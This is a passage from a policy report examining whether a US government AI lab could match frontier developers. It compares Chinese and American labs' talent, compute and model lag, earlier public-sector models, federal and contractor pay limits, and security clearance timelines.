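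Even so, a large group of former OpenAI or Google researchers would have been hard to miss. Roughly 18 months after its founding, DeepSeek got within about four months of the frontier, mainly with people who had learned the work in Chinese universities and at DeepSeek itself. It has also kept most of them. TechNode reported that only ten of V4's nearly 300 researchers and engineers had left, although at least five core members had left since the middle of 2025.

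### Moonshot

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in Beijing in March 2023 with friends from Tsinghua University, including a former member of his student rock band who took charge of model training. Yang had a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University and had interned at Google Brain and Meta's AI laboratory, according to Caixin Global (2026). He had therefore learned about language models partly through short student internships at American companies.

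Moonshot AI had 40 employees when it raised its first $60 million, according to the online encyclopaedia Surf Wiki. *Moonshot AI*, an entry in another online encyclopaedia, gives 200 for 2024. *谁在训练 Kimi K3 ?* ("Who is training Kimi K3?"), published by the Chinese technology site Leiphone in July 2026, introduced the model's contributors by boasting that each accounted for 700 million of the company's valuation. If that figure is in yuan, the team numbered in the low hundreds.

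Moonshot raised $1 billion in a February 2024 round led by Alibaba, $2 billion in May 2026 and $3.5 billion in July, according to the investment research firm Sacra. It launched its Kimi K3 model before the July round closed, so it built K3 with much less money than it has now. Its computing power is harder to establish. ChinaTechNews reported in *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) that a White House official had accused the company of training K3 on Nvidia chips that American law bars from China.

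Moonshot's K3 upset a common assumption in Washington that Chinese models were six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Interconnects called it "a true frontier model" and attributed its performance to good execution in known areas such as data, architecture and training environments. If that is right, Moonshot needed people who could make many familiar methods work together, not a secret method from inside OpenAI or Google.

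In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a 3-trillion-parameter model made by giving K3 more post-training (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 on its Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

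That position did not last. By Raschka's calculation, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because a model's lag grows by a day each day until its maker releases a better one.

K3 was much weaker at cyberattacks. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that British and American government testers gave it 32.2% overall in July, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one test that asked models to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. A government might want its own lab for this kind of work, so a good average score would do little to reassure it.

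### How large is the gap in general?

DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights, so studies of open-weight models give a broader view of how far such teams are behind. Epoch AI compares the best open and closed models on a general index of capabilities, and its *Open-weight models* reports a separate comparison of cyber skills. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, to test whether the gap depends on whether the questions are public.

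| Source | Models and tests | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, general index, December 2026 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model, cyber skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
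| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas, April 2026 | 8 months |

Three months probably understates the gap in overall ability, which may be closer to six to eight months. As Raschka notes, the gap is larger still if the leading companies have better models they haven't released. But a lab eight months behind the leaders would be far ahead of anything a government has built. Whether a model that old counts as frontier depends on what the government wants it for. It would do very well at analysing documents on a secure network, but it might be useless for finding flaws in an adversary's software before the adversary does.

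Ergo shows that being large and American isn't enough to close the gap. Amazon has more money and data centres than Moonshot, but its best open model is about three months behind Moonshot's.

### xAI and Meta

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and introduced it that July with 11 colleagues who had worked at companies including DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. One of them, Zihang Dai, had written the influential *Transformer-XL* paper on language models with Yang Zhilin, who was by then running Moonshot.

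xAI released its first model within four months of the announcement. In 2024 it raised $12 billion and installed 100,000 Nvidia chips at a site in Memphis, in what it said was 122 days. By July 2025 its Grok 4 model was at the top of Artificial Analysis's index. It had taken just over two years to go from nothing to first place, although other companies soon overtook it.

So a dozen people with the right experience, plus a great deal of money, were enough to start a frontier lab. The money seems to have made up for some weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) judges that Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably made inefficient use of the computing power that went into them. Half of xAI's 12 founders had left by February 2026. A public lab could likewise start with a small, experienced team and a very large computing cluster, but it should expect to replace much of that team within three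 years.

Meta was much better placed than xAI had been. The research firm SemiAnalysis judged Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, to be the first open model to approach the frontier, even though some of Meta's researchers had left to start the French company Mistral. In 2024 its largest Llama 3.1 model was only 71 days behind by Raschka's measure. After the next generation disappointed in 2025, Meta spent $14.3 billion on a stake in the data company Scale AI, put Scale's founder in charge of a new laboratory and offered researchers record pay. It also spent about $72 billion that year on data centres and other capital projects.

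The resulting models, Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full, came out in October 2026. Artificial Analysis scored Muse Wonder at 44, against 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and, by November, 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Muse Wonder Full did far better in at least one comparison, a ranking of models on realistic office tasks. It had 1,857 points, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (1,866) and ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro (1,846), according to the Chinese outlet 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

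It would be unfair to call Meta's effort a failure because of its weaker model, but Meta had more money, chips and famous recruits than Moonshot and has not clearly beaten it. The most likely explanation is how the two teams were organised. Moonshot's founders had known each other for years and built their team gradually, while Meta put highly paid strangers on top of an existing company and took more than a year to release a competitive model. A government that hired 300 star researchers in one summer might therefore get Meta's result, even if it could match Meta's pay.

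### How does knowledge spread between labs?

DeepSeek and Moonshot got some of what they needed from published papers, including Google's 2017 description of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. Knowledge also spreads when people change jobs and when researchers at different companies gossip.

A new product can give other developers a useful hint even when its maker explains very little. Once OpenAI had shown that a reasoning model was possible, other labs knew the effort would be worthwhile, and several built their own within months. Epoch AI cites a similar case in biology, where a small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, with limited public information.

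Open weights let a new team study how DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models are built. The team can also skip pretraining and practise the later stages of training first, as the Allen Institute did with Tülu 3.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models on answers from R1. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters then scored 72.6% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, so there is a limit to how much a small model can learn this way. Epoch AI estimates that distillation can cut the computing power a lab needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

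In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling Claude on a large scale. Moonshot allegedly used thousands of fraudulent accounts. The Decoder argues that the poor results of Moonshot's K3 on cyberattacks fit the accusation. Companies try to stop their public models from helping with attacks, so a rival that copies the answers would not pick up the skill. But Moonshot may have just put less work into cyber skills. Epoch AI notes that a model normally needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to become good at long tasks, so distillation can't account for everything K3 does.

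An American public lab could use most of these channels. It could read the papers, recruit people and start from an open-weight model, although the best ones are Chinese and it might have to settle for Ergo. Distillation would need permission. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' outputs to build competing models. A government might negotiate an exception, but its lab would then depend on an existing AI company for training material.

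### Can a follower take the lead?

Copying has a built-in delay. If a follower needs one month to work out how a new model was made and three months to train something similar, its version will appear four months after the original, and by then the leader may have released another. Even if the follower could work out the method immediately, training would still take three months, so it needs ideas of its own to get ahead.

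People who learn by copying can evidently go on to do original work, as those at two Chinese companies have. DeepSeek invented ways to reduce the memory a model needs and to simplify reinforcement learning, which other labs then adopted. Moonshot developed a new way of connecting a network's layers that matched the usual design with 20% less computing power.

Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that labs with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can overtake them. Labs use most of their computing power for experiments, so a lab with fewer chips can try fewer ideas. Leaders can also borrow ideas from followers, especially those who publish their work, and can keep their best models private to prevent distillation. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

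That handicap comes from a shortage of chips, which a rich government could avoid. If computing power is the main difference between the leaders and competent followers, as Epoch AI concludes, then a public lab with a competent team and a frontier-sized cluster could do better than DeepSeek has. The United States could afford such a cluster. A low-budget public lab that relied on talent to make up for a lack of chips would probably stay behind, though Epoch AI does not rule out that a breakthrough as big as reasoning models could close the gap.

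### Models that public institutions have built

Public bodies have trained language models for years, though none has stayed near the frontier. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state-funded research body in Abu Dhabi, came closest. In September 2023 it released Falcon 180B, a 180-billion-parameter model trained on up to 4,096 rented Nvidia chips. The model performed between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, depending on the test, which put it less than a year behind the frontier.

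The Falcon team was tiny, with 14 authors on the main technical paper. Several of them had worked on Falcon's training data as employees of LightOn, a small French company. Three soon founded their own company, Adaptive ML, and another joined the AI company Hugging Face. The institute's later models were much smaller, reaching 34 billion parameters in 2025. It may have chosen to specialise in small models, but losing four people is also a serious setback for a team of 14.

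Two Swiss federal universities, in Zurich and Lausanne, and the national supercomputing centre built the Apertus models. About a hundred people contributed, as part of a national programme with 20 million Swiss francs in funding, not counting computing time. The larger of the first two models, released in September 2025, has 70 billion parameters. In the developers' own tests of general language understanding, it matched Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was then over a year old and had not been a frontier model even when new.

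Spain's Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained ALIA-40B on the public supercomputer MareNostrum 5, emphasising Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. Singapore put S$70 million into a national programme in 2023, and its researchers first trained small SEA-LION models from scratch for South-East Asian languages. They later switched to adapting open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, which gave them better results for the money.

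The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives a rough idea of how much computing each of these models took:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| SEA-LION 7B (2023) | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 4 × 10²² |
| ALIA-40B (2025) | 40 billion | 9.4 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
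| DeepSeek-V3 (2024), for comparison | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

None of these training runs was large by the standards of the leading companies. Epoch AI's very rough guess for OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the compute used for Apertus. Tan and colleagues blame Europe's shortfall on the way it divides time on its public supercomputers. Many national projects each won some time to train a model in their own language, so no single project had enough for a frontier model.

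But computing power can't be the whole explanation, because training Apertus took nearly twice as many operations as training DeepSeek-V3, and Apertus scored far lower on standard tests. Some of the difference comes from the Swiss team's choices. The team covered more than 1,000 languages and left out material whose owners had objected to AI training. It also chose a design that uses all of the model's parameters on every token, which is simpler than DeepSeek's but needs more computation to reach a given level of ability.

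The rest of the gap is probably due to a mixture of skill and practice. DeepSeek had its own cluster and had already trained two generations of models, so its staff had made many of their mistakes before V3. The Swiss researchers shared their machine with other scientists and were attempting their first model of this size. More chips would have given them more practice, so it is hard to say how much of the gap was due to people and how much to computing power. Hiring a few people who had already trained a model of this size would also have helped.

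The American national laboratories have the supercomputers and some of the skills needed to build a frontier model. In 2023, engineers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory showed that they could split a trillion-parameter model across 3,072 chips of the Frontier supercomputer and keep the chips working efficiently. They were testing the method and did not train the model to completion. Argonne National Laboratory's AuroraGPT project was initially discussed as a trillion-parameter model, but the main model its researchers had described by 2025 had about 7 billion parameters.

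These laboratories can therefore already run large jobs. They have had much less practice at choosing the data, planning a full-size run and doing reinforcement learning at scale, and nobody has given them as much of a machine as a frontier model needs for long enough to learn.

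## Could a public lab pay enough to hire the people it needs?

A public lab would have much less to learn if it hired people who have already trained frontier models. But these people work for some of the highest-paying employers, and federal law limits what a government employee can earn, so even a well-funded lab could be unable to offer a good researcher enough.

### What do the companies pay?

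Base salaries are the easiest part of pay to check, because an American employer that sponsors a foreign worker's visa must tell the Department of Labor what it will pay. In OpenAI's filings for 2026, research scientists had a median base salary of $360,000 and software engineers $255,000, according to Ellis' *OpenAI OpCo, LLC H1B Salaries* (2026). The highest salary for a research scientist was $685,000. Anthropic was offering research engineers up to $690,000 in 2025, according to Nguyen's *What top US tech firms pay their employees* (2025).

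Most of the pay comes in shares, which these filings leave out. OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee, the most of any technology start-up in history (Fore 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). TechSpot reported that this average covered about 4,000 employees and was 34 times the typical figure for 18 other large technology companies before they went public.

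OpenAI's stock pay has risen since, reaching $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which took the number from The Wall Street Journal. At that rate, stock pay would average $2.3 million per person a year if OpenAI still had the roughly 4,500 employees it had in July, or $1.3 million if it had already grown to the 8,000 it planned for December.

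These averages are probably well above what a typical employee gets, because a few enormous grants pull them up. Median total pay for software engineers at AI companies is a little over $500,000, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the think tank America First Policy Institute. That figure comes from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their own pay.

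The best guide to how pay differs by seniority is a rule of thumb in the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*: people who join AI companies straight from a PhD often earn twice the pay cap that applies to nearly all federal employees ($197,200 in 2026), and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. For a recent graduate, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent, but Can’t Attract & Keep It* uses an illustrative offer of $145,000.

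| Who | Yearly pay | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Recent data science graduate at a mid-tier technology firm | $145,000 | Salary only |
| New PhD at an AI company | About $390,000 | Total pay, at twice the federal cap |
| Median software engineer at AI companies | Over $500,000 | Total pay, as employees report it |
| Senior researcher at an AI company | About $1 million or more | Total pay, at five times the federal cap |
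| Average OpenAI employee | About $1.8 million | $1.5 million in shares plus an assumed salary of $300,000 |

The packages that make the news are much larger. Meta reportedly offered as much as $1.5 billion to recruits for its new laboratory in 2025. Only a handful of people have ever had offers of $100 million or more, which usually consist mostly of shares and pay out over several years. Hiring ten people at $100 million each, spread over four years, would cost a public lab $250 million a year. Meta's results since then suggest that this would be a poor use of the money, so the lower figures in the table matter more.

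### What can the government pay its own employees?

Most federal professionals are on the General Schedule, a pay scale of 15 grades with ten steps each. The government adds a percentage for the local cost of labour, which is 33.94% in the Washington area, according to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM)'s *Salary Table 2026-DCB* (2026). The total can't exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, a separate scale for senior appointees. Level IV is $197,200 and level I, the highest, is $253,100, according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026).

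The scale is a problem for junior staff too, because it ties starting pay to formal qualifications. In the scenario from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the graduate with the $145,000 offer applies for a Pentagon job that pays $55,000. Someone without a master's degree typically can't start there above grade 7. After waiting more than five weeks for a reply, the graduate takes the company's offer.

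Agencies have several ways to pay more than the ordinary scale allows. The most modest is a senior scientific post, which can pay up to $228,000, according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026).

An agency can also add a bonus of up to 25% of salary, or up to 50% with OPM's approval. A researcher at the top of the General Schedule would then earn $246,500 with the smaller bonus. The larger bonus would bring the total to $295,800, but a second cap limits most employees' total annual pay to $253,100, so the agency would have to pay the remaining $42,700 in a later year.

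The most generous option is critical position pay, which Congress created in 1990 for posts that need an extremely high level of expertise. Agencies used to need the president's written approval to pay anyone more than level I this way, but OPM changed the rules in August 2026. According to *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority* (Kupor, 2026), OPM's director can now approve a higher salary if the agency supplies market data and shows that it needs to pay that much. The new rules set no upper limit.

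So a government employee can sometimes earn more than about $250,000, but agencies have hardly used the option. In 2025 they had permission for 65 such posts and were paying only 25 people this way, according to OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026).

In May 2026 Trump approved the first large exception, which allows up to 400 posts paying up to $400,000 for people who run investment programmes related to national security. The recruits will be investment professionals, engineers and lawyers working on things like mineral supplies. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, wrote in *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026) that no earlier administration had sought and obtained approval to pay more than level I.

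An AI lab could ask for the same treatment, but the law allows only 800 of these posts across the whole government. If the 400 investment posts and the 65 older ones all count toward that limit, 335 are left. That would be enough for the illustrative lab's 300 core staff only if other agencies took no more than 35.

Researchers would also find the terms unattractive. OPM reviews each post annually, and an employee who has been notified of this can't appeal if the agency later cuts the extra pay. A researcher could give up valuable shares for a high salary, then lose that salary when a new administration took office.

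Mahmood suggests a new programme that would let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal hiring and pay rules. A public lab would need about 30 people who can plan a frontier run, so the programme would cover most of them but none of the lab's other staff.

### Would recruits have to sell their shares?

Many experienced researchers own shares in the company they would be leaving. If they became federal employees, a criminal law (18 U.S.C. § 208) would bar them from working on any contract, investigation or similar matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or their spouse's.

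A researcher who joined a government-operated lab while holding $10 million of OpenAI shares could probably design reinforcement learning tasks. They could not negotiate permission to train on the outputs of OpenAI's models or help decide whether the lab should buy OpenAI's coding tools. A junior engineer could stay out of such decisions, but a research director would face them regularly.

An ethics official can tell the researcher to stay out of particular decisions, grant a waiver if the financial interest is small enough not to matter, or require a sale. Up to $15,000 in shares of listed companies is automatically exempt, but this doesn't help someone who holds millions. Mahmood writes that experts from industry often hesitate to join the government because they would have to sell most of their shares in private technology companies.

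A forced sale can cost an employee less than it seems, because the Office of Government Ethics can let them postpone capital gains tax by putting the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds. The employee still gets the market price, but misses any later rise in the value of what they sold.

Shares are harder to sell when they have no public market, but many AI company employees' shares will soon have one. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to list on the Nasdaq exchange, and OpenAI is expected to list in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Employees can usually sell after a waiting period of a few months following a listing. Some will become rich enough not to care much about their next salary, so the year or two after the listings could be an unusually good time for a public lab to recruit.

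The shares that employees have not yet earned are a bigger obstacle. Companies typically grant shares in instalments, and someone who leaves early loses the rest. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share price rose so fast in the first half of 2026 that revaluing some of its debt produced an accounting loss of $80 billion. After a rise like that, the unearned part of an older grant could be worth many times a year's salary. A researcher who moved to a public lab that matched their official yearly pay might still give up a very large amount of money.

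The Trump administration has tried to get round this by letting people take leave from their companies to work full-time for the government while keeping their deferred pay. The arrangement began with Tech Force, a programme for recruiting technologists, and Kupor says the investment posts will use it too.

That could work well for someone who goes from a bank to a minerals programme, but it would suit a frontier lab much less. Researchers on leave from Google would have a financial stake in Google and a job there to go back to, so they would have to avoid decisions that affected the company. If many of the senior staff were on leave from the same few companies, the lab would also depend on those companies to keep granting leave.

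### Why can a contractor pay more?

The staff of a GOCO lab or an FFRDC are not federal employees, so the General Schedule and section 208 don't apply to them. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, gives this as one of its main reasons for proposing that a new AI lab be set up as an FFRDC. The proposed lab would test and study models, not train frontier ones, but the pay rules would be the same for a lab that trained them.

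Conflicts of interest remain, but the sponsoring agency can write its own rules for them into the contract. It could reasonably require the lab's leaders to sell their shares in possible suppliers, while letting an engineer who works on data storage keep theirs. That flexibility could help as much as higher salaries when the lab is trying to recruit 165 people with some experience of frontier models.

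The sponsor also has a say over pay. The Department of Energy, for example, approves its contractors' pay structures and their yearly budgets for raises. A contractor can propose much higher salaries for AI researchers, but the department may not agree to fund them.

A statutory cap limits how much of each person's pay the government will reimburse. Congress set it at $487,000 in 2013 and told officials to raise it each year in line with an official index of labour costs. By 2025 it had reached $671,000, according to the White House's *Contractor Compensation Cap for Contracts Awarded on or after June 24, 2014* (2024). The index then rose from 167.0 to 172.905, so the cap for 2026 should be:

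$671,000 × 172.905 / 167.0 ≈ $695,000

The consultants Shire and Buchanan (2026) calculated the 2026 cap on how much contractor pay the government will reimburse, in *Government Contractor Compensation Cap for Calendar Year (CY) 2026*, after the government's auditors failed to publish their usual December notice. The cap covers salary, bonuses and deferred pay. Auditors can also refuse to reimburse pay below the cap if they think it is unreasonable for the job.

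The median software engineer in Mahmood's data earns less than $695,000, so a contractor could match that pay and charge all of it to the government. It could do the same for most new PhDs, but not for senior researchers who earn $1 million or more.

There are two ways around the cap. The first is for the operator to pay the excess from other money, since the cap limits only reimbursement. It could pay someone $2 million if it found the $1.3 million above the cap elsewhere, perhaps from donations or the fee it earns for running the lab. A university with rich alumni might manage this for a few people. The government would have to monitor who the donors were, because a gift from OpenAI or Google would bring back some of the influence the arrangement was supposed to avoid.

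The second is in the U.S. Code, which lets the head of an agency make "narrowly targeted exceptions for scientists, engineers, or other specialists" if the agency needs them to keep its access to important skills. The people who plan frontier training runs seem to fit this description, so the energy secretary could approve higher pay for them without waiting for Congress to change the law.

### What would the payroll cost?

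Contractors that run public research centres are free to pay more than the government does, but ordinary pay at these centres is usually not much higher than in the civil service. The Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC run by Carnegie Mellon University, has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That is about $186,000 per person, which has to cover buildings, equipment and administration as well as salaries, so the average employee must earn less than that, though the best researchers may earn more.

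The table below multiplies seven levels of pay by the illustrative lab's 300 core staff and compares each total with two annual computing bills. The smaller bill, about $1.75 billion, is the cost of renting 100,000 chips for a year at $2 an hour each, the price DeepSeek used in its own estimate. The larger, roughly $80 billion, assumes that Anthropic's computing commitments, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion, are spread evenly over ten years.

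| Level of pay | Per person | 300 core staff | Share of a $1.75 billion computing bill | Share of an $80 billion computing bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software Engineering Institute, whole budget per head | $186,000 | $56 million | 3% | 0.07% |
| General Schedule cap | $197,200 | $59 million | 3% | 0.07% |
| Critical position pay at level I | $253,100 | $76 million | 4% | 0.09% |
| Ceiling for the new investment posts | $400,000 | $120 million | 7% | 0.15% |
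| Median software engineer at AI companies | $500,000 | $150 million | 9% | 0.19% |
| Cap on reimbursable contractor pay | $695,000 | $209 million | 12% | 0.26% |
| Average OpenAI employee | $1.8 million | $540 million | 31% | 0.68% |

These totals leave out benefits, payroll taxes and the lab's other 700 staff. The Software Engineering Institute has about 700 employees, so its $130 million is a reasonable guess at what the rest of the lab would cost.

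The most expensive option, $540 million a year, is a lot for a research laboratory but not for a frontier developer. OpenAI had $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent nearly $21 billion, not counting stock pay. At that rate, it spends $540 million in about two and a half days.

The lab would not need to pay everyone $1.8 million. Its payroll would be about $202 million if the 30 people who can plan a frontier run earned that much, another 135 with some frontier experience earned the contractor maximum of $695,000, and 135 capable newcomers earned $400,000. Only the 30 planners would earn more than the government would normally reimburse, and the excess would come to $33 million a year.

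The planners are probably worth more than the average OpenAI employee, so this estimate may be too low. Paying them $5 million each would raise the payroll to about $298 million, of which $129 million would be over the cap. An agency would then need to grant 30 exceptions, or a donor would need to give a very large sum, but the payroll would still be small compared with the cost of the chips.

For the United States, the main obstacle to paying these salaries is political. A government that can afford the computing can also afford the payroll, and the law is less of an obstacle than people often assume, because officials already have the power to make exceptions. But an official who used that power would have to explain, perhaps to the physicists who design nuclear weapons at Los Alamos as well as to the public, why a researcher at a public lab earns several times the president's $400,000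 salary.

The 400 investment posts suggest that an administration will break with custom on pay when it cares enough about the work. The ceiling for those posts is no higher than the president's pay, which suggests that an administration won't offer more than that. Pay at that level would be enough to compete for people straight out of a PhD, but not for senior researchers.

Paying more could also start a bidding war. Stock pay made up about 11% of OpenAI's total costs in the third quarter, so the company could give a few dozen people considerably more stock to keep them without much effect on its finances. A public lab would do better to look for people who already have a reason to leave than to try to outbid their employers.

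Smaller programmes are limited by their budgets. The European Future AI Lab's €160 million a year would pay 300 people about €530,000 each if the lab spent nothing on anything else. It would have to recruit people who will work for much less than OpenAI pays, or hire far fewer than 300.

### Who already works for less?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, has recruited well while paying far less than the companies do. When the investor Ian Hogarth took charge of its predecessor in June 2023, the responsible department had one full-time frontier AI researcher. Two years later the institute had more than 100 technical staff.

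Over that period it advertised jobs for researchers and engineers at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. It could offer that much only by adding a technical-skills allowance to ordinary civil-service salaries. At $1.30 to the pound, £145,000 is about $190,000, roughly half the median base salary of a research scientist at OpenAI, who would also get shares.

Several of its recruits could have earned much more by staying in industry. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer, had worked on governance at OpenAI.

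The American counterpart, CAISI, has remained much smaller. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, for which Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024, enough for a few dozen people. That April it too attracted someone any AI company would have wanted, Paul Christiano, who became its head of AI safety. Christiano had helped develop the method of training models from human feedback while at OpenAI, but was running a nonprofit by the time he joined the institute.

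Outsiders can't easily tell how long people stay at either body. CAISI's first director left in February 2025, shortly after the change of administration, and the institute got its present name and a new mission that June. Mahmood wants Congress to establish the institute in law and give it more money, partly to protect its work from political turnover. A researcher considering a large pay cut would reasonably worry whether the job would still exist after the next election.

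Many technologists are also at least curious about working for the government. Tech Force received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, according to Mahmood, and by June 2026 it had hired roughly 200 of a planned 1,000 people. But expressing interest takes only a few minutes. Most of the jobs involve modernising government software, and few of the applicants will have trained a large model.

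Some researchers leave industry for universities. The Federation of American Scientists reports that many top people have been looking for university posts, despite "drastically lower salaries", because they want more freedom in what they study and publish. It gives no numbers, and many researchers seem to be moving the other way. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, a 2026 essay by Frazier and Bharat Chandar, describes friends and colleagues leaving Stanford, the University of Texas and other universities for the AI companies. Both chose to stay, but they study AI's effects on society and don't build models.

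### Would people who train models accept the same pay cut?

The UK institute, a testing body with modest pay, attracted several people who had led research at OpenAI or DeepMind. A better-funded lab might well attract the 30 people it would need who can plan a training run. It could also pay them far more, since a contractor's $695,000 is more than three and a half times the top salary the UK institute advertised.

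But testing models and building them attract different people. Many of those who joined the UK institute wanted to reduce the dangers of AI. Testing gave them a direct way to do that, along with early access to models from several competing companies. Some of the same people would refuse to help build another frontier model, especially for a military customer. Others might see a public lab as a safer place to build one. It isn't obvious which group is larger.

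The UK institute also had little need for some of the specialists who are hardest to replace, such as engineers who can keep 100,000 chips working together for weeks. Testing a finished model mainly takes researchers who can design good experiments and get the most out of someone else's system. The engineers may care less about public policy than safety researchers do, and the companies need them badly, so a public lab should expect to pay them close to the market rate.

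Good researchers also want good equipment. According to Frazier, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day that the median OpenAI researcher works, and staff at the leading companies use models that are months ahead of anything the public can buy. A public lab would have trouble offering such tools at first, however well it paid. A lab that trains models would also have to buy the chips before it could expect researchers to join, whereas a testing body can recruit without a large cluster.

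A public lab that did open science could also attract people by promising them the freedom to publish, and could compete with universities for those who are tired of corporate secrecy. A lab that built models for the intelligence agencies couldn't make that promise, and it would have to turn away anyone who failed to get a security clearance.

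## Could enough researchers get security clearances?

A public lab that did open science would need few or no security clearances, but one that trained models on intelligence reports or treated its model's weights as a national secret would need many. Only US citizens can normally get a clearance, and many of the people who know how to train a frontier model are foreign.

### How does someone get a clearance?

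To get a clearance, a researcher needs an agency or contractor to sponsor them for a job that involves classified information. According to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the department's contractors choose a candidate before starting the clearance process, so a researcher without a clearance can still apply for a job.

The recruit fills in a long form about past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, arrests and drug use. Investigators check the answers against records and interview people who know the recruit. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, does most of these investigations. Officials then weigh the findings and decide whether to grant the clearance, a stage called adjudication. Some posts also require a polygraph, which records pulse, breathing and sweating during questioning. The CIA and the National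 Security Agency (NSA) use polygraphs routinely, so a lab that worked inside their networks might have to require them too.

A Secret clearance covers information whose release could seriously damage national security, while Top Secret covers information whose release could do "exceptionally grave damage". The Department of Energy has its own clearances, L and Q, which are roughly equivalent to Secret and Top Secret respectively, according to *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025) from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with clearances. Both also give access to nuclear secrets (Restricted Data). An AI lab at Los Alamos would probably use L and Q, and its operator would have to drug-test recruits who needed them, under the rules in the department's *Defense Nuclear Security*.

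Even staff with a Q clearance can see a piece of classified information only if they have a "need-to-know" for it, as Sandia National Laboratories' *The DOE Personnel Clearance Process* explains. That would be awkward for an AI lab, where researchers learn a lot from other teams' failed experiments.

### How long does it take?

ClearanceJobs reported that an initial Top Secret clearance for Pentagon contractors took an average of 243 days in September 2026, with 20 days to start the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication. The Department of Energy gave lower figures for its own contractors at a March meeting of the National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (transcript in NISPPAC, 2026). The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives averages for the whole government.

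| Group | Top Secret or equivalent | Secret or equivalent | Cases in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contractors, September 2026 | 243 days | 197 days | All |
| Department of Energy contractors, late 2025 | 141 days | 93 days | Fastest 90% |
| Whole government, spring 2026 (projected) | 146 days | 82 days | Fastest 90% |

The Department of Energy may well be faster than the Pentagon, but its average leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, so the real difference is smaller than the table shows. The government-wide figures are a poor guide for a contractor's researchers because they include a very large number of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs points out. For Top Secret jobs that also involve especially sensitive intelligence, the Institute for Law & AI estimates that clearance takes six months to over a year.

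All these numbers are somewhat suspect. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that more than 60% of the clearance data it reviewed was unreliable (GAO 2025).

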